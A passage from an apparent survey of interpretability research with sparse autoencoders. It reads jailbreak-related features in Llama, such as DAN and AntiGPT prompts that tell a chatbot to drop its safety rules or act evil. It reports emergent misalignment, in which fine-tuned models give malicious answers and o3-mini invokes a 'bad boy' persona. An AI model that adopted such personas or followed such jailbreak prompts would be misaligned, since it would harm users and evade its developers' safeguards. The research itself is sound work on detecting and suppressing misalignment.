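
The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a free component of length 0.6, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training works in much the same way, mostly by making small adjustments to random directions. If they are right, that would help explain why so many features depend on the seed.

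They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features that differed widely in frequency. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the true features and the other three found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features found were among the most frequent. When every true feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the other designs found almost none. These results support Song and colleagues' preference for TopK, at least where the data is a sum of separate features. They also mean that frequent features are more trustworthy, because they are more likely to return in another run and to match something real.

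### Reading an input as a list of entries

A catalogue makes it natural to look up every feature that is active on a word and treat the list as the word's meaning. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (August 2026) tested whether such lists support this reading in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If they do, "yellow shovel" should activate roughly the same features as "shovel", plus some for yellow, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

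The researchers wrote 200 series of phrases that began with a noun and added up to five adjectives, one at a time, within the sentence "This is a …". They recorded the features active on the noun itself and calculated the share that the adjectives had switched off:

R = (features active on the plain noun but not after k adjectives) / (features active on the plain noun)

If 50 features fire on "shovel" and 15 of them stop firing when "yellow" comes before it, R is 15/50 = 0.3. If features simply added up, R would be 0. In artificial data with known features, R came close to 0 for sufficiently large SAEs. In real language, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much the set of features changed and how much people would say the meaning had changed. They conclude that features don't simply add up.

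Some losses are legitimate, as when a feature for nouns directly after "a" stops firing because an adjective comes between them. Absorption could also cause losses, if a feature for a particular kind of shovel replaces the general one. The measure also counts a weak feature that drops just below its threshold as much as a strong one that disappears. A TopK SAE can't pass the test, because its number of active features is capped. If the limit is 64, five new features have to displace five old ones, so R is at least 5/64, or about 8%.

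The sets contain information about meaning. Bolik and colleagues compared 30,000 snippets from the Pile by the features they shared and found coherent groups, such as one about political conferences. But for single words in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, the overlaps between feature sets recovered categories such as birds no better than the model's activation vectors did. The overlaps also had almost no relation to people's judgements of how typical each member is of its category (a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin). The activation vectors matched these judgements poorly too, and the overlaps followed the similarities between those vectors more closely than the human judgements. This suggests that the mismatch with human concepts comes partly from the model, not only from the dictionary.

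If a feature is on the list for one prompt but not for a second, that is weak evidence that the model has stopped representing the concept. It helps to check how strongly the feature fired on the first prompt, whether one of its nearest neighbours has replaced it, and whether it also disappears when the same change is worded differently.

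## How have catalogues been used, and did their findings hold up?

### Reading one entry step by step

Feature 87027 in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, has a public page on Neuronpedia. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found the feature in May 2025 and described it in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). Their results let us follow most of the process of interpreting the feature, from a first guess to a better one.

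To find the feature's top examples, the researchers ran 500,000 chat conversations and 500,000 samples from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 strongest from each set. The strongest chats include "DAN" prompts, which ask a chatbot to play a character that can "Do Anything Now" and has no safeguards. A reader might guess from these chats that the feature detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

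The same examples suggest a narrower guess, "a request to play an evil character", because the DAN prompts that activate the feature specifically ask the character to be evil. The automatic description, written by Claude 4 Sonnet, doesn't help us choose between the two guesses, because it lists jailbreaking, unethical instructions and evil themes as alternatives.

The next step is to test the guess on new text that could disprove it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes two ways to do this with a language model. The model can write text that has the supposed trigger but lacks the concept, to see whether the feature still fires. It can also paraphrase an activating text in different vocabulary, to see whether the feature stops firing. For feature 87027, a reader could try a DAN prompt that asks only for swearing, a villain's speech from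 a novel, and an evil DAN prompt rewritten without the words "DAN" and "evil". If the villain's speech activates the feature as strongly as the prompts do, the feature doesn't depend on jailbreaking.

Feature 33274, in the same layer, is better described as an "opposites" feature than as a second jailbreak feature, because it fires on text about opposites and antonyms in general. Its top examples include "AntiGPT" jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to do the opposite of what it normally would. A reader who looked only at these striking examples could mislabel the feature.

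A comparison with similar features narrows the guess for 87027 further. A third feature, 78960, responds to the casual tone of answers from a supposedly uncensored AI. All three features relate to jailbreaks, so evil distinguishes 87027 from the other two. The page's list of nearest features would show whether they are also near neighbours. The fellows report that 87027 and 78960 have cosine similarities of 0.081 and 0.127 with the direction in which harmful training had shifted the model. If they shared only that direction, their cosine with each other would be 0.081 × 0.127, or about 0.01, no more than expected from two random directions.

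A co-firing list counted by token could easily omit the connection between features 87027 and 78960, because 87027 fires on the request and 78960 fires on the reply.

In the last step, steering, the researchers raised feature 87027 and prompted the model to make a wish. It answered with a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. When prompted to choose historical figures for a dinner party, it listed Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. Neither prompt mentioned evil or jailbreaks. If the feature only marked attempts to remove safety rules, we might expect a more compliant model, but these answers express a villain's aims. The researchers' name for the feature, "Evil persona", therefore fits better than the first two guesses. The evidence is only two published answers, however. Steering with 33274 and 78960 on the same prompts would show how specific the effect is.

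### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The fellows found these features while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious in general. Betley and colleagues had discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with a dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer. Their method has four steps:

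1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, and calculate how much each feature's average activation changed.
2. Rank the features by their increase and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer the original model with each candidate. Keep the features that produce the most misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Read the top examples and promoted tokens of the features that remain.

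Ten features remained. The team called the most effective one, which ranked tenth, the "toxic persona". People and the language model o3 read the top examples, which came from public web text and chats. According to the fellows' post, both studies found features that fire strongly on jailbreak personas such as DAN and AntiGPT.

OpenAI also found evidence of personas without using the SAE. The team rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers, and some of their written reasoning then referred to a "bad boy" persona, AntiGPT or DAN. Because the dictionary came from a different model, this evidence supports the general explanation more than the interpretation of any particular feature.

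In this study, the team chose the ten features because steering with them made GPT-4o misaligned, and interpreted them only afterwards. That effect alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the features' entries correctly. Steering against the toxic persona feature provided better evidence, because it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on several different datasets. The feature's activation also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even when the team used a single prompt.

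This is good evidence that the feature controls misalignment, but weaker evidence that "persona" is the right label for it, because the grader counted any malicious, illegal or unethical answer as misaligned. A feature for toxic speech in general might have produced the same result.

The fellows partly replicated the result in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. For each model, they picked ten relevant features by hand from the 200 closest in direction to the change. Setting all ten to zero in a single layer significantly reduced the share of misaligned answers and kept the models coherent, though some misalignment remained. The squared cosines between the ten Llama features and the change add up to 0.11, so if the features are at right angles to each other, they account for only about 11% of the squared size of the change in that layer.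 They still had a large effect on behaviour.

But the ten features also grew stronger, by a smaller amount, in models trained on good medical advice. Comparing a model before and after training therefore also picks up effects of fine-tuning unrelated to misalignment, and these can be hard to separate from misalignment itself. For example, feature 110281 in Llama tends to fire on requests for nonsense. When it was raised, the model's advice for making quick money began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a "temporal rift". Bad medical advice is made up, so training on it might strengthen this feature without making the model malicious. Ablating the ten features one at a time would show whether this one contributes to misalignment.

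Comparing misaligned models with control models avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* made this comparison and found that the feature that had weakened most appeared to represent the usual helpful assistant. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1%, and no other feature realigned the models as strongly. Becoming misaligned therefore seems to involve losing the assistant character as well as gaining another.

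Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same two-sided pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers.

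They also searched a million web documents from a training corpus for the origins of these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Like reading top examples, this search finds text that matches the features but can't show that the features came from it. Testing that would require training a model without such documents. Still, three groups using different models and dictionaries have now reached similar conclusions, which is unusually good support for a finding that began with SAE features.

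### From a known fault to an audit

Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning during training. In some cases the toxic persona feature's activation rose before their tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment. If this holds for new training runs, a developer could stop training before the behaviour appeared.

However, the team found the feature using models it already knew to be misaligned and prompts that brought the problem out. An auditor examining a new model may have neither. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a later study from OpenAI, also starts with misaligned answers that someone has already found. These methods are better suited to explaining a known fault, or watching for its return, than to certifying that a model has no others.

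An auditor also needs to know what the catalogue leaves out. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 4,000 of them had no description, and suggests that Goodfire may have removed many harmful features. That would be a reasonable precaution in a public release, but safety auditors would lose some of the entries they most need.

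### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues used the Goodfire catalogue to study texts rather than the model it describes. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features fired anywhere in the text. This gives each text thousands of labels, whatever its source.

One of their applications was an audit of training data. Tulu 3 is a chat model that its developers fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts and responses. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs and looked for features of the prompts that went with unexpected features of the responses. They measured association with normalised PMI:

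NPMI = PMI / (−log₂ p)

where p is the share of texts with both features. It is 1 if two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. The pair A and B in the earlier worked example, with a PMI of 3.32 bits and p = 0.02, would score 0.59. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the method keeps only those whose descriptions have little in common. A pair can therefore look surprising simply because one of its descriptions is wrong.

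In the Tulu data, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response. The link came from maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then identified five properties of the prompts that might trigger the phrase, including having several parts and mentioning a character.

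To test whether the model had learned this pattern from the data, the researchers wrote new prompts that varied the five properties and gave them to Tulu 3. It used the phrase, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never did. Tulu 3 also used the phrase in answers to some coding questions, so the habit had spread beyond mathematics. It did so more often when the questions had several parts and a character, two accidental properties of the maths prompts, than when they had neither.

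This is one of the easiest catalogue findings to trust, because anyone can check it without the SAE by searching Tulu 3's answers for the phrase. The phrase also has a plausible origin, since the model that generated the training data was given it as a formatting instruction. Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to look for correlations in the data, and it missed this one.

They used the same labels to compare chatbots. Grok 4 asked for clarification of ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models of the time, by about 20 percentage points. This and similar comparisons used 3.5 million tokens with the SAE, and 25 to 28 million with two methods that used only language models. The SAE's advantage was smaller with only two sets of answers, because much of it comes from labelling each text once and reusing the labels. A language model judged whether each answer had the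 property being compared, so these results are somewhat less certain than the finding about the Tulu phrase, which anyone can search for.

### Storms, sea ice and shear flow

With scientific models, researchers can also use physics to check whether a feature means what it seems to. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts the weather on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. They trained SAEs on the eighth of its 16 layers and compared the features with existing maps of tropical cyclones.

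Feature 3243, one of 4,096 in its dictionary, identified cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. Only about one point in 10,000 was in a cyclone, so if precision and recall were both 0.48, the feature would wrongly flag only about one in 19,000 of the other points. On maps, the feature follows individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021.

A feature could do this by responding to any strong rotation of the air, so MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied its activation by 1 + γ at every step of a forecast of Ida, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. This can strengthen or weaken a storm that the feature already detects, but can't create one where the feature's activation is zero. Higher values of γ consistently gave a stronger storm. At 0.5 the storm grew out of control, while at the other values it kept roughly to its path and weakened over land.

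They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, wind speed v at distance r should approximately satisfy

v²/r + f v = g ∂Z/∂r

where f reflects the Earth's rotation, g is gravity, and ∂Z/∂r is the slope of a surface of equal pressure. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the eye, at 30 degrees north, a 10% increase in speed requires a slope about 20% steeper. The wind and pressure in the altered forecasts changed together in this way for moderate values of γ, and two more general physical laws also held approximately.

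This is a much stricter test than checking whether a steered chatbot mentions the right subject. But it doesn't prove that the feature itself contains the physics of a hurricane because, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out, the rest of the model may have repaired an unphysical change.

Their most surprising features are less certain. Two of them follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The model may have inferred the ice from the weather, or the two features may only follow the seasons, as sea ice and many other features do. Even a GraphCast with random weights had features with yearly cycles. A good test would be whether the ice features also differ between years with unusually high and unusually low ice extent. Other features turned out to follow GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather, which is easy to see on a map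 but would be hard to guess from a list of dates and activations.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, tried a similar approach on Walrus, a fluid model with 1.3 billion parameters, and had much less success. They studied a simple case, shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and can form whirls. They chose which of their dictionary's 22,528 features to examine by comparing each feature's total activation over time with enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling.

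The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy in the main simulation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values to see what correlations would arise by chance, and 99% of the shuffled correlations were below 0.30. About 10% of the features exceeded 0.30, so enstrophy did little to narrow the search. That threshold is also probably too low, because shuffling destroys the order of the time steps. Enstrophy and many activations change gradually, and any two quantities that drift steadily will be correlated.

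At an early stage, the top features looked similar in two different simulations. Feature 8245, for example, fired in the same columns of fluid in both. By later stages the features no longer looked similar, and the researchers found no stable match between features and familiar physical quantities. They can't tell whether the cause is Walrus, the SAE or their way of choosing features, and they warn against overinterpreting features just because they are sparse or consistent.

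The difference between the two studies may come more from the available checks than from the models. MacMillan and Ouellette had a label for every point on the map and changed the feature to see what happened. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked features by one number per time step for the whole fluid and didn't change any of them. Some features of Walrus might turn out to be readable after all if they were tested with maps of individual whirls and an experiment like the one on Hurricane Ida.

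### Discovering concepts and acting on them

SAEs have a mixed record, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on them a lower priority after several negative results. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs failed and succeeded at different kinds of task. In the tests where SAEs lost to simpler methods, researchers named a concept in advance and tried to detect it or make a model express it. In the successful cases, they were looking for a concept that nobody could have named as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself was ordinary.

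This difference makes sense. An SAE computes its activations from the model's, so they can't contain more information about a text, and a detector trained directly on the model's activations has an advantage. For steering, developers have already trained chatbots to follow instructions, so a prompt is hard to beat. But neither a detector nor a prompt helps someone who doesn't know what to detect or ask for, while a dictionary offers a long but finite list of candidates.

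A feature's precision also matters. In one of their examples, a model writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" is active before the model begins the second line, which ends in that word. This suggests that the model plans its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. A feature that fired on all animals would have been much less useful.

The strongest part of the argument is about the effect of errors. Someone who uses a feature to find a candidate concept can check that concept directly and then stop using the feature. An unreliable feature therefore wastes some effort in a search, but makes a detector or a steering method fail.

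The Tulu phrase fits this argument almost perfectly, because nobody would have thought to ask whether maths problems made a model hopeful, and the final test used only prompts and answers. The persona features fit it less well. Researchers found them without naming them in advance, but then used the same features to change the models' behaviour, with considerable success. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that a simpler method, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, so the SAE was useful mainly for suggesting an explanation.

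The weather results partly contradict this pattern. Cyclones were a known, labelled concept, and feature 3243 is the best-confirmed result in the study, while the unexpected sea-ice features are still only correlations. This isn't a clear exception, because the study compared the feature with single neurons. A classifier that used all 512 numbers at each point would be a fairer comparison, and it might well detect cyclones better.

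Walrus is the harder case for the argument that SAEs should do best when researchers are looking for unknown concepts. The researchers were doing exactly that, but they couldn't say clearly what most features stood for, so they had nothing definite to check. A similar difficulty arose in the atlas of cell models with the half of Geneformer's features that matched no biological database. Discovery works best when a person can put the result into words and test it on data that don't involve the SAE, which is easy in language but not in much of science.

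The argument also relies on published successes, so we can't tell from it how many promising features led nowhere. Jiang and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They had a language model check pairs of features that seemed correlated in internet comments and in the Pile, and the SAE's suggestions generally held up better than those of two other methods. A similar count for persona features or weather patterns would be much more informative than another striking example.
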